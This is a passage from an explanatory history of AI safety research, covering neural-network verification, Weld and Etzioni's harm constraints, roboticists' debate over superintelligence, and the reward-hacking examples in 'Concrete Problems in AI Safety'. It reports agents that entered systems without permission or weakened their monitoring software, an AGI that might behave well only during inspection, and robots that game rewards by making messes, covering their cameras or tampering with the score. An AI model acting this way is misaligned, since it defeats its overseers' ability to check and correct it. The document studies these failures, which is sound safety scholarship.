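Tacchella did not expect verification before release to be enough, because a robot can get into too many situations for a computer to check, and many are hard to describe in advance. He wanted engineers to add monitors that check safety conditions while the robot runs, and to keep them simple because elaborate reasoning might take too long. He also recommended soft structures, because "a safer 'mind' requires also a safer 'body'". The soft skins that engineers have tested on factory arms follow the same idea. A soft body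 limits the harm if a bad decision makes the robot hit someone, but it would not help with an AI that acts through computer networks.

### How to prove a limit on a neural network

Tacchella's research concerned neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. A 2003 survey concluded that neural networks did not fit the existing ways of developing and certifying software, according to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016). Pulina and Tacchella (2010) developed a verification method for a simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*.

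Each hidden unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The network then combines the results into an output. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the output always stays between two limits, whatever permitted input the network receives. Tacchella explained that no general procedure can settle every question in a logic that contains such curves, so they worked with a simplified network:

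1. Replace each number with an interval, and calculate an interval that is certain to contain every possible output.
2. If this interval lies within the limits, the real network is safe in this respect.
3. If it doesn't, try actual inputs from the suspect range in the real network. An output beyond the limits reveals a real fault.
4. If no such output turns up, treat the alarm as false, divide the range into smaller pieces and start again.

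Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that both calculate s(x). Its output is their difference, y = s(x) − s(x), which is always 0. An engineer wants to prove that y stays within ±0.15.

| Range of x | Range of s(x) | Calculated range of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | −0.231 to 0.231 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.500 to 0.622 | −0.122 to 0.122 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.622 to 0.731 | −0.109 to 0.109 |

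Over the whole range, the calculation allows one unit to output 0.731 while the other outputs 0.500. This can't happen, because both receive the same x, but the intervals don't record that connection. The proof therefore fails, although every input the engineer tries gives 0. After she splits the range at 0.5, the bounds for each half stay within ±0.15, and together they prove the limit for every x from 0 to 1.

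A tighter limit requires more pieces, and the engineer has to cut the range into 25 equal parts to prove that y stays within ±0.01. A network with ten inputs, each cut into 25 parts, would have about 95 trillion combinations to check. For some true statements, the process never ends. For example, the output never falls below 0, but the calculated interval always extends slightly below it, however small the pieces. Tacchella told Muehlhauser that such endless chains of refinements are possible, but that a reasonable number is often enough in practice.

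He said that this shows whether the outputs meet the specification, not which neuron does what. If the outputs don't meet it, the engineer can see where they fail and retrain the network on those cases. If the output were a robot's speed, she could prove that the robot never exceeds a limit, but not that it is going to the right place.

### Bottom-up and top-down research

Muehlhauser called Tacchella's approach "bottom up", meaning that it extends the methods that make today's limited systems safe. "Top down" researchers imagine the AI of several decades from now and use their speculations to choose problems to work on today. One of his examples of top-down research was work on paradoxes that arise when an AI reasons about changing its own decision-making code. These paradoxes are also a difficulty for the proofs that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted. Another example was the computer security problem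 of how to stop a program from leaking information, where an early theoretical description had started a field of research.

Tacchella did not know the work that Muehlhauser cited. He found it "visionary" and admitted that, as an engineer, he preferred a "reductionist" and "pragmatic" approach. Robots meant to become products within a few years needed methods based on existing technology. He would not do this other kind of work himself, he said, but such speculation could prepare the ground for more tangible results.

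Muehlhauser had a similar discussion in January 2014 with Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In *Conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014), Steinhardt wanted a sliding scale of problems, from those in systems of the time to those in systems a few decades later. He thought researchers made better progress when they could turn one very hard problem into a series of increasingly hard ones. Muehlhauser answered that a strongly self-improving AI differed in kind from a self-driving car, because people couldn't simply test it, switch it off, adjust it and test it again.

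Both views had merit. Work on a sliding scale gives researchers results they can check, which is hard when the system they are studying doesn't exist. But it can lead them to rely on repeated testing without noticing when that stops being safe. Steinhardt himself warned that the easier problems might need entirely different work from the harder ones.

### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

The top-down examples reminded Tacchella of *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which he often cited because it had made AI researchers more concerned about releasing autonomous agents. The paper describes two imagined agents that cause harm while following orders, and neither needs to be clever to do so. One is a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. The other is a software agent whose owner tells it to reduce disk use below 90 per cent,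 and it deletes irreplaceable files to meet the target.

To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni defined two constraints for a planning program. The state of the world is W₀ before the plan and W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ after each of its n actions in turn.

- **dont-disturb(C):** anything covered by C that is true in W₀ must stay true in every later state. This overrides the owner's orders.
- **restore(C):** anything covered by C that is true in W₀ must be true again in Wₙ, unless the order itself requires otherwise. The agent may make a mess while it works but should clean up afterwards.

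Both constraints compare the world with its starting state, so the agent doesn't have to repair damage that was already there. This also prevents dont-disturb constraints from contradicting each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Suppose an owner orders the agent to free up disk space, but tells it not to disturb the condition that every file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. The agent considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. The planner checks the deletion against the constraint and finds a conflict. It can copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If it can do neither, it must refuse the order.

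The constraint still has a loophole, because the planner could overwrite paper.tex with an empty file, which would free the space and leave a file of that name on the disk. A more capable planner would find more loopholes, which supports Yampolskiy and Fox's objection to rules. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. They assumed that the agent knows the complete state of the world, that only the agent changes it, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect, none of which is true of a robot in a home.

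They left out the part of Asimov's First Law about harm through inaction. They thought an agent that tried to prevent every accident might annoy its users, or spend all its time looking for danger and never do useful work.

Yampolskiy and Fox also cited Weld and Etzioni's paper. Both they and Tacchella referred to later work by Diana Gordon on keeping adaptive agents within safe limits. Weld and Etzioni had ended by asking how the safety of agents relates to software safety in general, and cited Leveson's survey. Yampolskiy and Fox did not take up that question.

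### What other engineers told the institute

Several engineers thought verifying one small part of a robot was more practical than verifying the whole machine. Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool, who also worked with Winfield on the ethical robot, described this approach in Muehlhauser's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014). A small program with explicit beliefs and intentions makes the high-level decisions, while other modules handle vision, movement and detailed planning. Engineers verify only the decision-maker. Fisher wanted to keep it small because proofs become impractical as the number of rules grows. He thought the decision-maker could keep this role even in systems that approached human-like general reasoning.

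Muehlhauser had raised a similar idea with Steinhardt, that an AI might have a verified core surrounded by unverified parts. His example was seL4, a small operating-system core that researchers had formally verified, although the software running on top of it was unverified. As with the proof about the ethical robot, this design would keep people safe only if the other parts gave the core correct information.

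Verification had already found faults that careful engineers had missed. In Muehlhauser's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), Platzer, of Carnegie Mellon University, recalled a model of the European train control system whose designers had chosen the braking point from a few simulations. A slight increase in speed caused a collision in the model. His group's verification tool, KeYmaera, also helped a colleague find two subtle flaws in the controllers of a robot for skull-base surgery, one of them a timing error caused by the system's inertia. Platzer later received a $200,000 grant for verifying AI that controls physical machines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*.

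Platzer distinguished verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). In Muehlhauser's *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*, Atkinson, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, said that testing and formal methods had little to do with ensuring desirable behaviour, because they only prevent errors in carrying out a design. Steinhardt agreed that researchers were fairly good at proving that a program met its formal requirements, but that it was much harder to write requirements that captured what people wanted.

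This was one reason MIRI did not concentrate on verification. In *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, the institute distinguished checking that a system meets its specification from deciding what the specification should be. It chose to work mostly on the latter, partly because fewer people were doing so. It also warned that an AGI, unlike ordinary software, might behave well during an inspection because passing would help it achieve its goals. MIRI still regarded the two kinds of work as complementary, since a proof is of little use if the engineers have specified the wrong thing.

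The interviews are weak evidence of what robotics researchers thought about catastrophic risk. Muehlhauser asked Tacchella about "long-term AI safety" but not about extinction or superintelligence. In Muehlhauser's *Roland Siegwart on autonomous mobile robots*, the Zurich roboticist explained why he preferred models that engineers can understand to black boxes, but the two did not discuss catastrophic risk. The researchers' silence on the subject does not mean that they dismissed it.

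### The reach of neural-network verification in 2025–2026

By 2025 and 2026, verification tools could handle much larger networks than those Pulina and Tacchella had studied. For some image classifiers with millions of parameters, the tools could prove that slight changes to a picture would not change the label. Exact methods may still take exponentially long in the worst case, so tools for larger networks often use approximations, which can raise false alarms, as the intervals did above.

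Testing alone can't give engineers very high confidence when they need it, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for quantitative guarantees based on a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a way of checking one against the other. Such a guarantee can allow a small probability of failure, which makes it closer to a factory performance level than to the certainty that Yampolskiy and Fox preferred. But a household robot's specification would have to define harm, whereas the specification for the network in the example above needed only two numbers.

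## Roboticists answer the superintelligence argument, 2014–2017

The engineers whom Muehlhauser interviewed said little about superintelligence, mostly because he did not ask. In July 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people could lose control of an AI far more capable than themselves, and that they should start preparing long before anyone can build one. Within months two well-known roboticists, Rodney Brooks and Alan Winfield, told the public not to be alarmed. Some of their colleagues had already considered the subject for a professional association.

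### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 panel members, at least five of whom had worked on robots. Sebastian Thrun built driverless cars, Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone built robot football teams, Alan Mackworth had proposed robot football as a research problem, and Andrew Ng had taught a model helicopter to fly itself. Two other members, Oren Etzioni and Diana Spears, had tried to make agents obey something like Asimov's First Law. Etzioni wrote the 1994 paper with Weld, and Spears had published her work on adaptive agents as Diana Gordon.

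Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced rapid progress and had recently paused their experiments, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to nearer problems, such as malicious software that could learn about people and then secretly act against them. Panel members agreed that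 more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a more exact definition of an intelligence explosion to help researchers estimate its likelihood.

This interim report gives the members' conclusions but very little of their reasoning. It mentions "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" without explaining what that rationale was. It also does not separate the roboticists' views from those of the other members.

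Winfield recalls in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017) that a journalist phoned him about the meeting, and the two agreed it was a rather dull case of scientists behaving responsibly. But that Sunday's headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent the next couple of days denying it on the radio.

Bart Selman, who chaired the panel with Horvitz, wrote in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, but that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

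### Tools without intentions

Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and founded Rethink Robotics, whose two-armed factory robot Baxter works near people. In November 2014 he replied to famous people in technology who did not work on AI, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. The article does not mention Bostrom. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

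Brooks thought the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, avoids the stairs, and circles over one spot for as long as its sensors detect dirt rattling in the airflow. But it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house. Baxter stops when its arm hits someone, but its software does not connect the person in its way with the person who trained it. A malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm and an understanding of what people want, and Brooks saw no sign of either. In a video that The Robot Report quoted, he said that AI systems lacked the intentionality "even of an insect". Daniela Rus, who later ran the MIT laboratory that Brooks had led, made a similar point in *Remarks on AI* (Rus, 2017), calling AI "just a tool", neither good nor bad in itself.

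This accurately describes the robots of 2014, but Bostrom's argument does not require malevolence. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reply to Etzioni, who had also dismissed the threat. They located the danger in a process that searches for the best way to reach an objective more intelligently than the people who specified it. People might be unable to predict its actions or undo them. A machine can pursue an objective without understanding its purpose, as even the Roomba does when it pursues quieter airflow with no concept of dirt.

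Brooks also objected to this version, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that the machine might well understand this and still have no reason to stop, because its designers had left those problems out of its objective.

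A machine can predict harm accurately and still cause it. If a machine running a factory has two plans, plan A might produce 90 units and harm nobody, while plan B produces 100 units and does 5 units of harm to the neighbours, which the machine predicts exactly. If its objective counts only production, the machine chooses plan B. If the objective subtracts a weight w for every unit of harm, plan B scores 100 − 5w, and the machine prefers plan A only when w is greater than 2. Better predictions do not change w. The helpful and aggressive robots in Bristol also differed in how they weighed harm.

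Brooks's claim is more plausible for a machine that tries to work out what people meant by an instruction and then does that. But somebody first has to build a machine that reliably has this aim, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

### Winfield's sequence of "big ifs"

Winfield's reply was closer to Bostrom's actual argument. He wrote it for the *Observer* in August 2014, and on his blog Winfield (2014) gave the submitted text the title *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*. For the danger to become real, he argued, five things all have to happen:

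1. People build an AI equivalent to a human being.
2. The AI fully understands how it works.
3. It improves itself until it is superintelligent.
4. It starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

He concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but improbable. He gave no probabilities, though the result depends heavily on them. If each step has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 3 per cent chance. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the figure rises to 33 per cent.

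Winfield argued in notes to the article that the second and third steps were especially unlikely. In his view, an AI as clever as most people could not redesign itself, because it would need the knowledge of its entire design team and some insight that the team had missed. He also expected each gain in intelligence to be harder than the last, which would slow the process.

These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion but weaker reasons to doubt superintelligence, because human engineers could keep improving the AI themselves. That route leaves out steps 2 and 3, and if each of the other three has a 50 per cent chance, the overall chance rises to 12.5 per cent. If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is right, step 4 is also not independent of the others, because a capable system will seek resources for almost any goal, and the system will have a reason to prevent step 5. Even 3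 per cent would be high by the standards of factory engineers, who spend money to prevent much less likely failures that could kill one person.

Winfield had estimated how much energy it would take to evolve human-level AI in a computer. He put the energy needed to simulate and test a single creature with a brain as complex as a person's at 0.1 exajoules. He multiplied this by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to allow for many generations, other species evolving alongside it and failed runs. The total, 100,000 exajoules, was nearly 200 times the energy humanity used in 2010. The estimate is a strong argument against artificial evolution, but that was only one route to human-level AI, and engineers did not have to take it. The AI systems that followed came from training neural networks on text and photographs that people had already produced.

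Yudkowsky's phrase "privileging the hypothesis" means singling out one possibility for attention without evidence that favors it over the many others. Winfield compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about faster-than-light travel, which he thought nobody should do merely because someone can describe its misuse. He thought the gap between the AI of 2014 and general intelligence was at least as wide as the gap between existing spacecraft and faster-than-light ones. Russell objected to a similar comparison by Andrew Ng, who had likened fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell pointed out that companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable, so a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

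In the same article, Winfield agreed "100%" with Bostrom that hardly anyone was working on how to control a superintelligent AI. He counted himself among the few who were, through his work on ethical robots and the British principles of robotics.

### Slow progress in perception and manipulation

Brooks also thought that dangerous AI was very far away. He wrote that it would need a direct understanding of the physical world, a deep understanding of people, and hands or other tools that could outdo human ones. He thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch like a bird, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a hundred years of building such aircraft. They had done it by working out the mathematics of stalling rather than by adding computing power. He expected that, with spectacular luck, there would be AI with the intentions of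 a lizard within 30 years.

Winfield agreed that computing power would not be enough. In February 2014, responding to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029, he said that a cathedral needs a lot of marble, but also a design and people who know how to build it. He thought intelligence depended on having a body, and that nobody yet knew how to design a robot's body and mind together.

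Both roboticists knew from experience how hard it is to make robots work in the physical world. However, the argument for catastrophic risk depends less on robots' dexterity than Brooks assumed. A system that works through computer networks can send messages, spend money, run other machines and pay people to do manual work.

Russell replied to the argument that superintelligence was far off by writing that if an asteroid were due to hit the earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. His reply resembles the objection to the EURON roadmap's ten-year limit. Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers and found that 67.5 per cent expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Etzioni treated this as evidence that they saw no threat, but Russell was among those who gave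 that answer.

Brooks's evidence about forecasting also counts against his own forecast that human-level AI would take centuries. He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and a suspicious number of predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

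Some readers on LessWrong, the forum where many people concerned about superintelligence met, sided with Rodney Brooks. In the thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one found him "a little glib" but agreed with most of what he wrote, and thought safety research was probably mostly premature.

### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, warned against judging a machine's competence from its performance as we would a person's. Performance is how well the machine does one task, while competence is the broader ability that the task would indicate in a person. If a person can label a photograph "baby with a stuffed toy", it is safe to assume that they could also point to the baby and would know where its mouth is. The image software of 2014 could produce the label but could locate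 the baby only vaguely, so it was no use to a robot that had to change a nappy. Brooks also thought that a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool the software.

Brooks (2017) developed this into a general account of bad forecasts in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, where he complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and what it would do to jobs. In a magazine version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he counted an AI with values different from ours that might try to destroy us among the "things that are not going to happen".

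Brooks's distinction between performance and competence is useful, and it exposes an error in forecasts that infer general intelligence from one impressive demonstration. But his own chess example shows why the distinction offers limited reassurance. He wrote that a chess program does not know that it is outsmarting its opponent, or even that it is playing chess. The program can still win. Similarly, people could lose control of an AI system that performed well enough at persuasion, programming and planning, even if it lacked what Brooks would call competence.

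Russell made a related point against the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, he wrote, yet they survive only because people allow it. A machine would not have to match people in every respect to gain control over them. It would still need to do many things well in situations its designers had not prepared it for, so Brooks was right to ask how far each success generalises.

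### Jobs, weapons and who gets the money

Both roboticists thought that fear of superintelligence took attention from problems that deserved it more, but they had different problems in mind. Winfield listed climate change and bioterrorism in 2014. That October he told a public debate in Britain that his colleagues would be horrified if their robots merely enriched "the 0.1%", and that robotics was too important to leave to free-market capitalism. Richards, in *Ethical robotics*, reports a talk in which Winfield's concerns included lost jobs and robots that can fire weapons. By 2017 Winfield was asking whether the AI that decides on loans is fair, whether anyone can find out why it made a bad decision, and how everyone could share the wealth that robots create. He said AI needed "good old fashioned (and rather dull) safety engineering". He had helped to write BS 8611, a British standard for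 identifying ethical hazards in robot design and reducing them much as designers would physical ones.

Brooks worried much less about robots taking jobs. Brooks (2016), in *Why Robots Aren't a Real Threat to Jobs*, compared robots with the electric drill, which made builders more productive. According to MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014), he feared that there might not be enough robots. He called worrying about intentionally evil AI an "immense waste of time" because he wanted engineers to build better AI. Motherboard saw a "great irony" in his reassurance, because his own company's robots could leave people without jobs. It accused both Brooks and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had warned of catastrophe, of dodging nearer threats such as drones and unemployment.

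The complaint has some force, because a newspaper that fills a page with killer robots has less room for unfair loan decisions. But the same people often worked on both kinds of problem. Russell campaigned against autonomous weapons, and he cited social media as an existing case of a badly specified objective, where software designed to maximise clicks learned to manipulate people's preferences. On that view, research on the distant danger could also help with a present one. Dafoe and Russell also rejected the suggestion that people who discuss risks are ignoring benefits, writing that nobody accuses an engineer who studies reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

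### What each side misdescribed

Brooks described his opponents as afraid of an AI that hates people and may arrive soon. Some newspapers and films did present the danger that way, but Bostrom had not written about malice or an imminent breakthrough. Winfield was more accurate and allowed that a superintelligent AI might do harm by accident. But he introduced the subject through "wealthy middle-aged men" hoping for immortality and "Apocalypsarians" expecting doom, which gave *Observer* readers little idea that the argument could be about engineering. In 2017 he called an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy", a harsher word than "improbable", but added no argument to those of 2014.

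Russell in turn described much of the opposition as denial and said he suspected tribalism. He complained that the sceptics had not even tried to explain why nobody would ever develop superintelligent AI. Winfield, who had never claimed that, had given reasons for thinking superintelligent AI was distant and for expecting self-improvement to slow down. Russell's article does not discuss those reasons.

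Russell also read too much into a 2016 report from AI100, a long-term Stanford study that grew out of the AAAI panel. Peter Stone, one of the roboticists on that panel, chaired the group that wrote it. The report said that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell took this as a claim that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible, but the sentence was about the robots in films. He was right that the report gave no evidence for calling such robots probably impossible.

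### Roboticists who took up the problem

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The signatories included Leslie Pack Kaelbling, who works on robot learning and planning at MIT, and Murray Shanahan, then professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. Horvitz and Selman also signed. Etzioni did too, so signing did not imply agreement with Bostrom.

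Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, made alignment part of her research. Her robots had to work out what the people around them wanted, and in 2016 she and Russell, with colleagues, described this problem as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot therefore does best by watching, asking and learning, and has a reason to treat an order as evidence of what the person wants.

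The following year Dragan, Russell and others applied the idea to badly written objectives in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target by following dirt paths and keeping off the grass. She writes a reward function, the numerical score that the robot tries to maximise, and checks it on a map with no lava. An ordinary robot that later met lava might cross it, because the written score includes no penalty for lava. Dragan's robot instead considers which scores the designer could have meant, given the map she had in mind. The score she wrote is consistent with lava being either very good or very bad, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round it.

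This method is a direct technical response to the second step of the catastrophic-risk argument, that designers specify goals imperfectly. But a home is full of things the robot's designer never considered, so a robot that avoided all of them would get little done. The method also works only if the robot detects that the lava is new. Dragan, a roboticist, now leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

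### The arguments in 2026

Brooks was right that progress in physical robots would be slow. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around almost any American home, or one that could reliably help an old person with even a single task such as getting out of bed. He still does not expect a robot with a six-year-old's understanding of people before 2050.

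Software has moved much faster. At the start of 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Coding is still a job, but AI agents now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brooks had expected the dangerous abilities to arrive together, including hands and an understanding of the physical world, but the abilities an AI needs to act through computers came first. Winfield's second and third steps also look less remote, since AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones. A model doesn't need to understand its whole design if engineers and other models share the work.

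Of the roboticists' claims, the claim that AI systems are mere tools has held up least well. By late 2026 developers and testers had described real incidents in which agents did things nobody had asked for, such as entering computer systems without permission or weakening the software that monitored them. Nobody has settled whether these agents have intentions in Brooks's sense, but the damage did not depend on the answer. The agents could plan, try another way when blocked and choose steps their users had not foreseen, so the incidents differ from the ordinary tool accidents to which a defender of Brooks might compare them. They support the claim that an AI can pursue a task in harmful ways without malice. They are much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently, because people discovered these cases and could respond.

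In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicted that developers would surround large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most agents, with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". His 2014 essay had not discussed safeguards of this kind. He expected the next decade's arms races to be over these mechanisms, most of which nobody had yet invented. He presented them as a way to avoid annoying, dangerous or stupid products and did not mention catastrophe.

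In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, a page on his blog that includes a talk from June 2025, Winfield (2025) still denied that AI itself poses an existential threat and said that he feared "human stupidity" much more. But he now emphasises different harms: the energy and water that AI consumes, its use by criminals, and the work of badly paid people who label its training data and watch violent videos to filter them out. He also said that AI was creating many new jobs, but not good ones.

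In February 2025 Winfield attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell led, and was pleased to find strong agreement on the need for regulation. The participants' call to action included mandatory incident reporting, which he had lobbied for. Such a rule could cover an agent that exceeds its instructions as well as a robot that injures a worker, and investigators could apply it without deciding whether the machine had meant to do harm.

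## The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

While Brooks, Winfield and Russell argued about superintelligence in public, six machine-learning researchers wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain five ways a learning system can do harm that nobody intended. Three of the researchers worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. The others were John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who had discussed research strategy with Muehlhauser two years earlier. Dario Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

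### The vacuum-cleaner world

Students of AI already knew the example of a cleaning machine that could score well by making a mess. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) described the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift as one plausible measure of how well an agent vacuums a dirty floor. They warned in a footnote that a clever agent would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up.

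A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* sets the example in a world with two squares. The agent detects which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move left or right, suck up the dirt or do nothing. If it could also dump dirt and were scored on the amount it collected, it would maximise its score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back onto it. Russell and Norvig recommend giving a point for each clean square at each time step instead.

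Suppose both squares start dirty and the agent has 1,000 steps. Sucking up a load of dirt takes one step, and so does dumping it.

| Measure | Agent cleans, then stops | Agent keeps dumping and cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| One point per load collected | 2 | about 500 |
| One point per clean square per step | about 2,000 | about 1,500 |

The first measure is harmless in the book's basic version, where the agent can only move and suck up dirt, but the same measure becomes a problem when somebody gives the agent a new ability.

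*The Vacuum World*, a program on a University of Washington course site, closes the loophole another way. It awards 100 points for each piece of dirt the agent is holding and deducts one point per step, so an agent that drops a piece and picks it up again only loses points. An agent that could fetch dirt from outside, as in the 1995 footnote, would still gain points.

Russell and Norvig also advised against letting an agent score its own performance, because it could get a perfect score by deluding itself. The robot in "Concrete Problems" can cheat in both ways, by creating messes to clean up or by closing its eyes so that it sees none. Amodei and colleagues do not cite the textbook, so they may have come up with these examples independently, but they thank Peter Norvig for detailed feedback.

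### Why they chose an ordinary robot

Amodei and colleagues thought public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. They argued that researchers could discuss accidents without them, because these cases tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Chris Olah's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described its five problems as "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems.

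Amodei explained the choice to Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found their work thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test on real systems, correct and test again. He also thought they were writing about the same problems as he was. He said that if a system more powerful than people had these faults, it would produce some of the scenarios Bostrom described.

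Researchers could therefore use the cleaning robot to work on part of Bostrom's problem without accepting any forecast about superintelligence. The example did not address Muehlhauser's objection to Steinhardt that people may be unable to switch off and retest a strongly self-improving AI. Amodei hoped that work on current systems would clarify longer-term issues, which is reasonable as long as later systems fail in similar ways.

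### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. They defined an accident as a case where designers have a task in mind, but the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Cleaning-robot case |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out something people care about | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
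| Reward hacking | The robot can score well without doing the task | It covers up messes or disables its vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | It throws out a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | The robot tries something dangerous in order to learn | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh factory chemicals in an office or washes a pet with soap |

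The first two problems come from a wrong objective. In the third, the designers know what they want but can't check often enough whether the robot is doing it. The last two can arise even with the right objective, because the robot hasn't learned enough about the world. Amodei compared such a robot to a child who has never touched a stove and doesn't know that pressing a button will light it.

A robot can score higher by reward hacking than by doing its job. Suppose an office has ten messes, the robot can clear one a minute, and it loses a point each minute for every mess it still sees. If it works steadily, it sees nine messes after the first minute, eight after the second and so on, and loses 45 points in all. If it covers its camera at the start, it loses no points, even though the office stays dirty.

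Amodei and colleagues thought such cases had general causes beyond careless design. A robot sees only part of its surroundings, so its designers have to reward something it can measure. They may notice that a robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The reward must also be calculated somewhere, such as in a sensor or a computer, and an agent with enough access could tamper with the calculation.

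"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists many partial remedies for reward hacking. Designers can combine several scores, although one trick may work on all of them. They can cap the reward, but a robot with its eyes closed would still reach the cap. They can also leave a loophole open as a "trip wire" and stop the agent if it exploits the loophole, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

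The oversight problem is how often to involve people. Amodei told Baum that nobody would buy a robot that asked about every object it found. But a robot that doesn't ask needs quite subtle judgement, since a concert ticket is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after. The paper suggests training in which the robot sees its true score only some of the time, for instance in one practice run out of ten, and learns which easier-to-observe signs predict it. The amount of visible dirt may predict what a careful inspection would find. Sweeping dirt under a rug would make it a poor predictor, so a robot trained towards the true score would have a reason not to do this.

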